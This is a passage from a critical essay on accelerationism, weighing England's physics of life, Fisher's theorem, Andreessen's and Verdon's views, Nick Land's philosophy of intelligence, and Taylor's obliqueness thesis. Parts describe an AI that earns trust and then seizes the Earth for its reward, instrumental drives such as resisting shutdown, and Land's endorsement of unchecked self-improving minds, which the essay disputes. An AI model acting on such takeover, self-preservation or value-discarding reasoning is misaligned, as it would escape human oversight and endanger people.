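where $\langle Q\rangle$ is the average heat, $\Delta S$ is the change in the system's own entropy, and $P(\text{undoing})$ is the chance that the copying reverses itself in the same amount of time. The harder a copy is to undo, the more heat the copying must give off. England then estimated the minimum for *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes. One cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold its proteins together, and each bond lasts around 600 years if left alone. So a new cell is extremely unlikely to fall apart into food. The heat that a real bacterium gives off turned out to be less than three times the minimum.

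But needing to release a minimum amount of heat does not push a system to release more, just as a car needs fuel to climb a hill but can burn fuel without climbing. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) restates the result as a limit on growth. More heat raises the maximum growth rate, while greater durability and organization lower it. David Ruelle, in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), rederived England's relation with different methods and found the physics credible. He too writes only that a replicator that gives off more heat has "the potential to grow faster".

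The same limit also makes durable things harder to copy. England considered an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour, using a reaction that supplies about 10 kilocalories per mole. RNA lasts about four years, so copying it that fast takes at least 7 kilocalories per mole, which the reaction can supply. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so DNA couldn't copy itself at that speed with the same fuel. Verdon and bayeslord, by contrast, write as if preserving a pattern and copying it went together.

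Organisms don't always do better by giving off more heat, either. When food is limited, a bacterium that wastes less of it can produce more offspring. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) examined three models of processes in living cells. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo within cells, was most efficient at intermediate fuel concentrations, not when it gave off the most heat. A model of a biological clock could keep time most regularly at an intermediate rate of heat production. The third model, of how senses adjust to a signal, showed no clear relationship between heat and accuracy.

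England's second step does compare rival futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a system that an outside force keeps supplying with energy and that could end up in state A or state B. With some simplifying assumptions, they found

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \Delta\ln R + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

where each $\Delta$ stands for the value for A minus the value for B. $\Omega$ counts the microscopic arrangements that make up a state, so disordered states have an advantage. $R$ is the chance of getting back from the state to the start in the same time, so states behind high barriers are at a disadvantage. $\Psi$ is the average heat that the system gives off on the way to the state, divided by temperature, and $\Phi$ corrects for how much that heat varies from one path to another.

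Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of a row of three wells. At first it is equally likely to hop left or right. Then an outside force shakes the left well and the barrier in front of it so that hopping back is equally hard from either side. If each barrier is ten times $T$ high, the particle hops left about 27 times as often as right, and the leftward hops typically give off heat while the rightward hops give off none. So the exponential preference that Verdon and bayeslord describe exists in this model.

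It exists because the other terms are equal. Suppose instead that reaching A gives off 5 units more heat than reaching B, but a barrier makes the return from A $e^8$ times less likely. Then B is about 20 times as likely as A, despite giving off less heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique of the e/acc argument on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but points out that nobody can calculate these other terms for anything as complicated as a planet. To find out whether life would arise there, you would still have to study the planet's chemistry in detail, just as you would without the equation.

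The equation also includes only the heat that a system gives off on the way to a state, and the system may stop giving off heat once it gets there. For example, a singer can make a wine glass absorb more and more energy until it breaks. England himself warned in a 2015 paper, quoted by a commenter on the critique, that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet."

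The popular version of the theory left out most of these conditions. An article in Scientific American quotes England as saying that the origin of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill." Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* did include the words "under certain conditions". England was more careful in Science Focus' *The origin of life*, where he acknowledged that something could be very good at harvesting energy without being able to copy itself. Jupiter's Great Red Spot, for example, has used up energy for at least 300 years and is nothing like an organism. New Savanna's *The physics of life's origins* (2017) quotes Sara Walker, who calls England's thesis "necessary but not sufficient" to explain life, because living things also take in information and respond to it.

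Verdon and bayeslord apply England's theory to the whole universe, where it doesn't hold. His derivation assumes that something outside the system supplies it with energy, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does this. A planet does get energy from outside, but it turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives on it. The critique's example is Mercury, which receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth but has no life. One commenter defends England by considering a smaller system, a region of air a hundred metres above the ground. Most sunlight passes straight through it, so any arrangement of matter that caught the light there would have an advantage. The equation may therefore favour complex structures in some systems. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the universe prefers civilizations.

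Black holes are an even bigger problem because they account for far more entropy than all the stars do, so a universe that favoured entropy would favour throwing everything into them. The critique gives the example of a civilization that turns all the energy of the Milky Way into waste heat. By keeping two black holes, each three times as heavy as the sun, from merging near an inhabited system, it would prevent as much entropy as it produces in more than three trillion years. A more generous estimate of the galaxy's output reduces this to a few hundred billion years, but the civilization would still have left total entropy lower than it would otherwise have been.

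That leaves the more modest idea that things that are good at copying themselves become common. This is just natural selection, and the physics adds little to it.

### Fisher's theorem

Verdon and bayeslord also appeal to natural selection. In 1930 the English statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more among types. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress because it makes firms and products more alike.

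Suppose there are three types of firm, equally common at first, whose numbers multiply by 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 each round. The average growth factor is 1.05. After one round the fastest-growing type is slightly more common and the slowest slightly less common, so the average rises to about 1.0516. The increase equals the initial variance of the growth factors divided by their initial average.

| Growth factors of the three types | Variance | Average at the start | Average after one round |
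|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.05, 1.10 | 0.0017 | 1.0500 | 1.0516 |
| 0.90, 1.05, 1.20 | 0.0150 | 1.0500 | 1.0643 |
| 0.90, 1.05, 1.10 | 0.0072 | 1.0167 | 1.0238 |

The second row supports the founders, since the variance is nine times as large and so is the increase in the average. The third row is the same as the first except that the worst type does even worse. This also raises the variance, and the average rises more than four times as fast, but it starts lower, and the total number of firms always stays smaller than in the first row. Variance helps when it comes from better types, and Fisher's theorem doesn't explain where better types come from. In each row, selection raises the average only until the fastest type has taken over.

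A better argument for variety is that people who try more things tend to find something better. This is sensible and doesn't need the theorem, but it assumes that failures stay small. Verdon granted in a March 2023 Twitter conversation that more variance brings more downside as well as more upside, according to the rough transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* on diyhpl.us. If one restaurant chain poisons its customers and goes bankrupt, the others carry on and learn from it, but a failure that destroys everyone leaves nothing to select from.

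The example also assumes that each type's growth factor stays the same as the mix changes, which isn't true on Alexander's lake. There, selection always favours the fitter type, but average earnings fall by 70 cents with each farm that switches off its filter, from $700 a month to nothing.

The theorem also doesn't show that the fittest type is good. A firm with a growth factor of 1.10 may have found a cheaper way to make insulin or a cheaper way to dump its waste in the river, and the calculation is the same either way. Alexander could use Fisher's theorem to work out how quickly a multipolar trap closes. Whether the winners leave the rest of us better or worse off depends on how they win, which varies from market to market.

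### From what happens to what to want

Even if the universe did favour growing civilizations, it wouldn't follow that people should. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that moral progress depends on resisting the struggle for existence. He later compared civilization to a garden that lasts only as long as somebody tends it, an image close to Alexander's.

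The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a more general argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903), partly aimed at people who treated "more evolved" as if it meant "better". If "good" meant "favoured by nature", asking whether something that nature favours is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it is a sensible question. For most of history, nature "favoured" the death of a large share of children, and hardly anyone thinks this was good. Moore called defining "good" in this way the naturalistic fallacy.

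A reader of the notes made the same point in a comment, which describes an imaginary doctor who could treat your middle-aged mother's cancer but won't. He explains that it is the will of the universe for the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body to go to younger living things, then spends the rest of the visit on the details of nitrogen mineralization. He may be right about the nitrogen, but that is no reason to let her die.

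The usual e/acc reply, at least as a critic reports it in the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, is that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This is a poor reply, because if the outcome is certain, nobody needs a movement to bring it about. The founders also don't behave as if it were certain. In the 2023 conversation, bayeslord describes acceleration as "baked into how the universe operates", but he also worries that governments might license the training of AI models, and he calls chip-making the most fragile point in the whole system. Verdon thinks a pessimistic culture could keep civilization from ever reaching the stars. If regulation or pessimism could stop the process, then people have a choice, and they need a reason to choose acceleration.

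The notes contain material for a better reply. Several of their recommendations have the form "if you want this, do that". For example, Verdon and bayeslord write that to maintain life and intelligence, we should learn to live in other kinds of bodies and look for energy beyond the solar system, where most of it is. On this reading, the argument starts from the judgment that life and intelligence are worth keeping, and the facts about competition only show what it takes to keep them. An engineer likewise designs a bridge to withstand gravity without thinking gravity good. According to a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon holds that a world with less consciousness would have less value. One can disagree with this moral judgment, but it doesn't commit Moore's fallacy, because Verdon needn't derive it from physics.

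This is the best version of the e/acc argument, and Alexander shares much of it. But he concludes that somebody should end the competition, while e/acc's founders conclude that those who value life and intelligence should compete harder.

But the argument works only if what survives competition is still what we wanted to keep. Suppose the musical families try to preserve music by giving up concerts so that they can grow as fast as their thrifty neighbours. Their descendants will be rich but will have no music. Verdon and bayeslord need the growth of intelligence to go together with whatever makes intelligence valuable, so their argument depends heavily on their claim that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones. If that claim is false, the better reply doesn't support the policy.

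They also argue that if every species in our evolutionary tree had been scared of being replaced by something different, our own higher form of intelligence would never have emerged. We are glad our ancestors didn't prevent us, but whatever comes to dominate the world will probably be glad that it does, if it can be glad of anything. If parasitic wasps could be glad, they would have the same reason to be glad of the wasps that first learned to paralyse caterpillars. So we can't judge from our gladness which successors are worth making way for, unless we already have some idea of what would make a successor good.

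### Praise for people and praise for intelligence

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen instead values technology and markets for what they do for people. He lists starvation, darkness, cold and disease as problems that technology has solved or can solve. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do now, and then a thousand times more. Like the economist Julian Simon, he considers people the ultimate resource, and he thinks the population could grow to 50 billion or more before we settle other planets. He also appeals to saving lives when he opposes slowing down AI, calling deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder."

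Andreessen's main evidence that the machine benefits people comes from the economist William Nordhaus. According to the manifesto, Nordhaus showed that those who create a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value, and the other 98 percent goes to society. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic, by a ratio of 50 to 1. The figure is good evidence against the view that inventors keep most of the gains. But it describes how gains are divided, so it can't show that a given technology does more good than harm. The maker of a pesticide might capture 2 percent of the value of the larger harvests while the chemical poisons a river downstream. The figure also comes from an economy in which people did most of the work and most of the buying, and that may change.

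Andreessen's praise therefore depends on the machine serving us, and he doesn't expect it to stop doing so. If it did, most of the manifesto's arguments would become arguments against the machine.

In the 2022 notes, some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves "post-humanists". They expect that consciousness will have to move into non-biological bodies to spread to the stars, and they regard working on this transition as one of the best ways to help civilization grow. They compare treating the human form as central to the old belief that the sun goes around the earth. Human welfare can still matter on this view, but the machine can deserve support without providing it.

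The movement attracts people for both reasons. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* praises it for reviving ideas that the extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, discussed on their mailing lists, including mind uploading and expansion into space. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who discussed the movement with Verdon on his podcast, describes it as a cultural counterforce to people who spread distrust of technology. Someone could join for Lonsdale's reason without having any opinion about what should come after humanity.

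The 2023 conversation shows how easily the two kinds of praise can be mistaken for each other. Andreessen, who says he isn't sure whether he counts as a full effective accelerationist, thinks the main problem since the 1970s has been stagnation, which has deprived us of gains in human welfare and turned politics into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. He concludes that we should push technology and growth forward as hard as possible. When he asks whether that is e/acc, Verdon replies, "Nailed it." Andreessen's summary doesn't mention Verdon's expectation that consciousness will leave the human body behind, and Verdon doesn't add it.

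Later, Amjad, another speaker, explains Nick Land's view that capitalism may be an alien intelligence working for its own benefit rather than humanity's. Andreessen adds that on this view people are its slaves. Amjad contrasts this with e/acc, which sees capitalism as something that keeps on giving, and Andreessen agrees that "it's actually good." They don't discuss whom it would be good for if Land were right. The founders' notes, unlike Andreessen's manifesto, include an answer, which is that a conscious successor could make the process good even if people didn't benefit.

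An innocent explanation is that in 2023 both kinds of praise supported the same policies, such as releasing AI models openly and opposing licences, so the speakers had little reason to distinguish them. But the founders also say that vagueness helped them. According to bayeslord, they were too busy to write long rebuttals and unintentionally left the ideas hard to pin down, which gave critics less to attack. Verdon says he wanted to spread a viral ideology of positivity because he had seen talented friends become depressed about the future. He had been through something similar, and thinking about the forces that produced life and intelligence had pulled him out of it. This might explain why he cares about the physics, which can give someone a sense of belonging to something larger even though it doesn't support his conclusions very well.

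The two men also view wealth differently. For Andreessen, material abundance gives people the freedom to decide how to live. Verdon worries that it removes the pressure on cultures to stay fit. In the conversation he says that companies "printing so much money" could let their cultures fester, and that an economic downturn was bringing back firms that care about performance. Andreessen has some sympathy with this, since he thinks a universal basic income would turn people into zoo animals and he admires striving much more than comfort, but he still wants people to do the striving.

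Andreessen's firm has kept promoting the human version. In January 2026 it reposted a 2023 episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen discuss the manifesto, with a description of how technology can improve quality of life and support marginalized communities.

The two positions differ sharply over which of two futures would be better. In one, 50 billion people live long and comfortable lives. In the other, there are no people, but a vast number of conscious machines spread much further and find far more energy. Verdon would probably reply that we don't have to choose, because people and machines can flourish together for a long time. But if we did have to choose, the machine future would be better by the standard in the notes. Someone who became an accelerationist because Andreessen promised cheaper goods and better medicine would have no reason to agree.

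## Nick Land, who accepts the bleak description and sides with the process

Nick Land and Alexander come closest to fitting the popular picture, in which both sides agree about what competition will do and differ only over whether to want it. Verdon and bayeslord expect conscious minds to win in the end, and Andreessen expects the machine to go on making people richer. Land expects it to discard people, and he doesn't object. But part of his case is a claim about how minds work, which Alexander couldn't accept without giving up his own remedy.

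Land cofounded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick in the 1990s. Sobchak describes it as a mixture of French theory, cyberpunk and rave culture, fuelled by a lot of amphetamines. Its members called themselves Marxists, but they thought there was no alternative to capitalism and wanted to speed it up instead of resisting it. Land burned out at the end of the decade and later moved to Shanghai. From 2013 to 2017 he wrote the posts collected in *Xenosystems*, which contain most of his writing on competition and intelligence.

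### Capitalism as an invasion

In 1993 Land called capitalism "an invasion from the future". He explained its early stages by the machine intelligence it ends in, as if that intelligence were assembling itself out of people who thought they were using it. Histories of capitalism usually go in the other direction, from merchants to factories to computers.

Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because later events don't cause earlier ones. It could be read as a metaphor, like Alexander's demon, for a process whose direction nobody chose, but Land seems to mean more than that. When Sobchak suggested that the spirits in the writings of Land's group must be allegories, Land replied that they were "not metaphors" and that "time-traveling AIs from the future" was roughly the idea. A reader can reject this and still take Land's forecast seriously, because the forecast needs only ordinary causation.

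The forecast appears in his 1994 essay "Meltdown". According to Epoch Magazine, Land treats trade, empire, finance and law as surface effects of a runaway process in which economic and technical systems amplify one another until markets, machinery and intelligence form a single circuit that runs without human direction. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes the essay's best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Alex Williams, writing in e-flux in 2013, explains that Land thinks even the human being can eventually be discarded as "mere drag" on the intelligence that capitalism is building.

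Alexander could have written much of Land's description as a warning. Both men think that nobody is in charge, that markets benefit people only for a while, and that the process, left alone, leads to a world without humans.

### What Gnon rewards

Land coined the word Gnon by reversing the initials of "Nature or Nature's God". The "or" lets believers and atheists use the same word. A king who thinks God protects his crops and a king who trusts his agronomists will both go hungry if the seed rots, and they can agree on that without settling whether God or nature is responsible.

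Neoreaction, the movement Land was writing for, had three main camps: religious traditionalists, ethnic nationalists, and people who put their hopes in technology and commerce. Land belonged to the last camp and doubted that the three could work together. He once told the technologists that they were English classical liberals, not reactionaries.

His bleakest account of Gnon is the post "Hell-Baked", where he describes himself as a Social Darwinist, by which he means that Darwinian processes have no limits that matter to us. He argues that everything of value "has been built in Hell", because only the death of enormous numbers of less fit creatures has ever produced anything complex. He adds that genes, individuals, societies and cultures all degenerate whenever they escape this pressure.

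The historical claim is mostly right about living things, and Alexander doesn't deny that selection produced human beings. The law of degeneration is much more doubtful. Land has in mind cases like cave fish, which lost their eyes once they no longer needed them. But people in rich countries have lived under unusually mild pressure for about two centuries, and they have produced more science and more music than their hungrier ancestors did. That is too short a time to show much about genes, but long enough to count against a law that is supposed to cover cultures too.

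Land's view of relief also leads him to oppose coordination, the one restraint that Alexander trusts. He prefers what he calls exit, meaning that people who disagree should separate and live under different institutions, and the results should show who was right. He thinks science and markets work this way, since a failed experiment or a bankrupt firm settles a question that people could otherwise argue about forever. A universal agreement to stop competing, which Alexander would see as a rescue, would remove the only test Land trusts.

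### Comply, capture or kill

"Meditations on Moloch" discusses two neoreactionary responses to Gnon. Land's is to comply with it. An ally who blogged as Nyan divided Gnon into four processes: capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. Nyan thought these had produced us and our wealth but would harm us when circumstances changed. He wanted to "capture" Gnon by keeping the processes inside a well-ordered society that would put them to use.

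Alexander has more sympathy with Nyan than with Land, but he thinks Nyan's plan would fail for the same reason as any other walled garden. Against Land, he argues that compliance won't save anything, because Moloch offers power in exchange for whatever you love most and then always makes the offer again. Alexander therefore wants his Gardener to kill Moloch.

This is a strong reply to most neoreactionaries. Many of them valued hierarchy, religion, large families or the achievements of a particular civilization, and hoped that everyone who had abandoned these would suffer for it. But if a firm of machines can outcompete a monarchy, Gnon will eliminate the monarchy too, so neoreactionaries who admire Gnon for destroying their enemies have reason to ask whether it will also destroy what they value.

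Alexander's objection is weaker against Land, who doesn't require competition to preserve the things Alexander says it destroys. Land wants it to produce more intelligence, so the objection would apply to him only if competition destroyed intelligence too.

Competition can reduce intelligence. A sea squirt swims as a larva, then attaches itself to a rock and breaks down most of its brain. Land himself complains in a post called "IQ Shredders" that modern cities attract clever people, take up all their time and leave them with few children. If he is right, economic competition is now reducing one kind of intelligence. His argument relies on a mind that can improve itself and use each improvement to make the next, which is more specific than competition in general.

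Land does not seem to have answered Alexander's essay directly. He comes closest in his posts about whether a superintelligence could be made to serve us, since Alexander's Gardener would be a superintelligence that holds human values.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. In the standard example, a superintelligent machine wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human morality better than any philosopher and still turn people into paperclips.

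Bostrom and Yudkowsky both defend the thesis but word it differently. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes both in her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). In Bostrom's version, the combination is possible "in principle". Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form, on which arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal, from a strong form, on which giving an agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal. The strong form is closer to a claim about what would be easy to build than about what could exist.

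People who accept the thesis also accept that minds with very different goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity among them. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that cures malaria both need electricity, and neither can finish its job if somebody switches it off.

Land thinks these drives are the only real purposes. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 post by the traditionalist critic Pollack, quotes Land's argument that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy means overgrowth. On this account, parents love their children because loving parents left more descendants, and the love later came to seem like an end in itself.

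Even if that is entirely true, where a value came from doesn't settle whether it is now a final value, and the orthogonality thesis isn't about where values come from. A woman who learns why her ancestors loved their children doesn't usually stop loving her daughter. Land also points out that evolution failed to make people care about copying their genes. He takes this as evidence that a clever creature won't remain loyal to whatever made it, and the use of contraception gives him a little support. But people didn't all start pursuing intelligence instead. They kept wanting other things, including sugar, music and gossip. Yudkowsky cites the same failure as a reason to expect that an AI will end up with goals its makers didn't intend, and this seems the better interpretation.

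In "Pythia Unbound," Land retells a scenario in which an AI answers questions and people reward it by pressing a button. It gives good answers until everyone trusts it. Then somebody asks for a cure for a rare disease, and it supplies the design of a virus that is actually a tiny machine under its control. The machines convert the Earth into equipment for pressing the button billions of times a second and protecting it from every threat, including the eventual expansion of the sun. Researchers tell this story as a warning, but Land sides with the AI and objects only to its goal of having the button pressed. He thinks it should ignore its reward, improve its own mind and rebuild the solar system as computing machinery.

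The researchers think an AI of that ability might go on wanting button presses forever, while Land thinks it would see through them. He also doesn't share the horror they would feel if he were right.

### The pill and the race

Land makes his main argument in a post called "Will-to-Think". It starts from a story that defenders of the orthogonality thesis often tell. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill them after taking it. The defenders conclude that an intelligent agent will likewise protect its present goals from change.

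In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent, and it may also change his values in ways he can't predict without the intelligence it provides. Land thinks Gandhi should take it. Refusing means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to doing right, and Land thinks this position undermines itself, because even considering whether anything ranks above thinking requires thinking.

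The change improves the story, since real learning is much more like the second pill than the first. A student who studies economics at university may come home with different politics, and she couldn't have known which. But Gandhi has more than two choices. He could take a tenth of the dose and see what happens, look for another way to become cleverer that is less likely to disturb his values, or spend a few years working out which changes to his values he would count as mistakes.

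The argument that refusal undermines itself doesn't work either. A man can think hard about whether to take a job that will leave him too tired to think, and accept it because his children need the money. He has used thought to reach his decision, but he doesn't value thought more than he values his children. And if any reason offered against Land counts as a concession to him, no reason could count against him. *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), a polemic by the philosopher Reza Negarestani, opens with a similar complaint about a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

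Land also argues, more practically, that the side that refuses the pill will lose. Suppose two machine minds are improving themselves. One accepts every upgrade, while the other wants to preserve the goal its makers gave it, so it checks each upgrade first and grows a little more slowly. The slower mind is in the same position as the musical families, with loyalty to its goal in place of music.

Anyone who accepts Alexander's account of competition should take this argument seriously, but it has two problems. First, a mind with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, also has every reason to improve itself, because a more intelligent machine can make more of them. It can put off making any until it has no rivals left, so its only disadvantage is the effort it spends checking that upgrades preserve its goal. Second, an unpredictable upgrade could remove the desire to become more intelligent.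 A mind that accepts every upgrade might develop a passion for chess problems and stop improving itself. To keep improving, it also has to check its upgrades, at least to make sure they preserve that desire.

Land could reply that selection takes the place of checking, because among thousands of minds, those that lose interest in improvement fall behind and those that keep it take over. That works with many minds, but if one gets far enough ahead to stop the others from competing, nothing selects against its goal, and it can check its upgrades as slowly as it likes. Alexander wants his Gardener to be in this position.

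Even if the racing argument is entirely correct, it does not refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, because a mind that would lose a race is still possible. The argument does threaten the hope that minds with human values will exist in the long run. Land and Alexander agree that this hope fails if competition continues. They disagree about whether a mind that had won would keep its original values, which is a disagreement in belief.

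Land and Alexander would still disagree even if they settled whether a powerful mind could keep human values. If Land convinced Alexander that none could, Alexander would lose his remedy and be more frightened. Land would have little reason to want a Gardener even if he came to believe that one could hold human values for a billion years, since he calls the pursuit of human aims "monkey business". He has also said that the prospect of our doom is no argument against his view of intelligence. He's right, since a theory can be both true and terrible, but our doom is a good reason not to welcome the process.

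Pollack thinks Land's own account of nature gives him no reason to cheer either. If there are purposes beyond nature, Land can't know that they all favour intelligence. If there are none, people are free to choose their goals, and Pollack may choose the health and happiness of human societies. Either way, he writes, "I'm with the monkeys." Land could say that Pollack's side will lose, but people often have good reasons to stay on a losing side.

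### Taylor's middle position

Taylor thinks both pictures of minds are wrong. The Diagonality Thesis is her name for the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Land never states it in that form, but his argument needs something close to it. Taylor objects that the standard theories of ideal reasoning leave too much open. They require an agent to be consistent and to learn from evidence, but they don't determine what it should want or what probability it should give to a hypothesis that no evidence could test.

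She also rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Her view, which she calls the obliqueness thesis, is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge as they get smarter and values that stay fixed. Some parts of an agent change as it thinks but don't converge.

She argues that agents tend to acquire more consistent values as they become more intelligent. Suppose a creature prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent each time it trades for a fruit it prefers. A trader can lead it through the same three trades all day, taking three cents each round. A more intelligent creature would notice and rearrange its preferences, so it is awkward to combine great intelligence with preferences this inconsistent.

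Another concerns the difficulty of telling values from beliefs. An agent of the standard sort chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability it gives to a state of the world $w$, and $U(a,w)$ is how much it values the result of doing $a$ there. Only the products matter, so one can double $P$ in some states, halve $U$ in the same states, and leave the choice unchanged. For example, one gambler thinks a coin is fair and cares equally about money won on heads and on tails. Another thinks heads is twice as likely as tails but cares half as much about money won on heads. They will accept and refuse exactly the same bets. If we can't tell from what an agent does which part is belief, and we expect beliefs to change with thought, it is hard to be sure that there's a separate part which doesn't. Taylor considers this weaker than the argument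 from muddled preferences, because a defender could say that some beliefs also stay fixed.

Taylor's most intuitive argument is about the terms in which agents express their values. A rabbit has preferences about grass and foxes but none about which arrangement of stars would be best, and its present preferences don't settle what it should prefer there. People understand more than rabbits but are in a similar position. Someone may care about free will or remaining the same person, then learn enough physics to doubt that the world contains anything matching the idea. They then have to decide what, if anything, their old concern applies to. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating old values into a new picture of the world. She suggests that even paperclips matter most to minds at about our level and would seem an unnatural category to a much cleverer mind.

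She admits that the arguments on all sides fall short of mathematical proof, and she offers hers as intuitive considerations.

Her arguments are more convincing as a description of human beings, whose values clearly change as they learn, than as a forecast about machines that nobody has built.

If she is right, Land gets part of what he wants. A Gardener would revise the values its makers gave it, so Alexander couldn't count on it to preserve ours exactly. But few rationalists want exact preservation. Yudkowsky proposed long ago that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which allows for a good deal of revision. And if minds don't all converge on the same values, where a mind starts still affects where it ends up. Someone who cares where it ends up then has reason to care where it starts, and Land's advice to build the cleverest mind possible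 and trust the result doesn't follow.

### Land and his admirers

The founders of e/acc took from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they attached it to a promise of larger and smarter civilizations. Land makes no such promise. "The acceleration isn't progress," he told Sobchak in 2025, calling it "a kind of entropy with speed attached." The remark is odd from a figure the movement reveres, and it is harsher in his own vocabulary, because he wrote in *Xenosystems* that for something to work is for it to reduce entropy locally. The e/acc notes praise futures that turn more energy into entropy. The two views are compatible in physics, since a refrigerator cools its contents by heating the kitchen, but Land values the local reduction in entropy, while the notes sometimes seem to value the increase in the surroundings.

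Land also differs from Verdon and bayeslord over what people can do. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he compares the situation to a brake failure. By the time a society starts to discuss whether it is moving too fast, he argues, it has lost the ability to decide, and events "increasingly just happen." He told Sobchak that nobody can command the process and that we can only cooperate with it. If the process accelerates without anyone's help, it isn't clear what Land's followers are supposed to contribute. Verdon and bayeslord worry that licences and pessimism could stop the process, so they have a reason to campaign.

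This may be why Land's name has spread further than his opinions. VICE describes a private party in San Francisco, hosted by the founder of *Palladium* magazine, where a crowd swarmed round Land. The invitation was headed "Nick Land Acknowledgement". Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, argues in *The no-human future* (2026) that technologists treat accelerationism as a revolutionary weapon, while Land glimpsed something much darker. On Land's account, nobody controls acceleration, so nobody can use it as a weapon.

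He isn't indifferent to everything human, either. In the same interview with Sobchak, he worried that mass immigration would destroy liberal societies, explaining that he likes liberalism. This preference is consistent with his belief that nothing human will survive the near future, but it suggests that his attitude is more mixed than his slogans.

Land expects the machine to serve us only until it can run without us. He agrees with Alexander on this, against Andreessen. Whether the machine will keep serving us is a question about the economy as much as about minds.

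## Whether markets keep serving people when machines can replace them

Andreessen and Land could accept the same history of the last two centuries and still expect opposite futures, because they differ over why it went well for so many people. If markets serve people because of something permanent about markets, machines that can do all human work are just another good invention. But if the reason is that markets have depended on human work, they could stop serving people once those machines exist.

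### The record

Economic historians estimate that the world produces more than ten times as much per person as it did in 1820. Average life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 now, and the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from roughly three quarters in 1820 to around one in ten. Alexander's rat example alone would not lead a reader to expect these gains. However, they did not all come from markets. Clean water, vaccines and schools came largely from governments, and life expectancy in China rose by more than twenty years under Mao, when the country had hardly any markets.

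The figure that Andreessen borrows from Nordhaus is better evidence about markets themselves. Nordhaus studied how much of an invention's value the inventor keeps as profit beyond the normal return on investment and risk. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), he estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming since the Second World War captured 7 percent of the gains in the first year. Their share then shrank by 20 percent a year, as patents ran out, rivals copied the idea and better products appeared.

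Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. After fifteen years he has kept about $34 out of $1,500, a little over 2 percent. Nordhaus's more elaborate calculation gives 2.2 percent. The share varies a lot by industry. Drug companies with strong patents can keep much more, while nobody keeps much of the value of better weather forecasting, because the knowledge is public. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

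The rest of the gains reach people mainly through the lower prices that competition causes. The factory owner in Alexander's example can't raise wages without losing customers to his rivals, and for the same reason he can't keep the savings from a better loom. So the pressure that Alexander blames for low pay also explains why inventors lose most of their gains to other people.

But a lower price only helps someone who has money to spend. If automated firms did most of the buying, inventors might still keep 2 percent of the gains, and most of the other 98 percent would go to those firms.

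### Why markets have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in detail how markets could stop serving people without any machine rebelling. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve us fairly well because they depend on us. We influence them deliberately when we vote or choose what to buy. We also influence them without trying, because no economy or government has ever been able to run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

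In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 percent. Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because she has earned money by doing something useful for somebody else.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. People who lost one kind of work could move to tasks that machines couldn't do, and total pay kept up with output. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern because it may be able to do the new tasks too.

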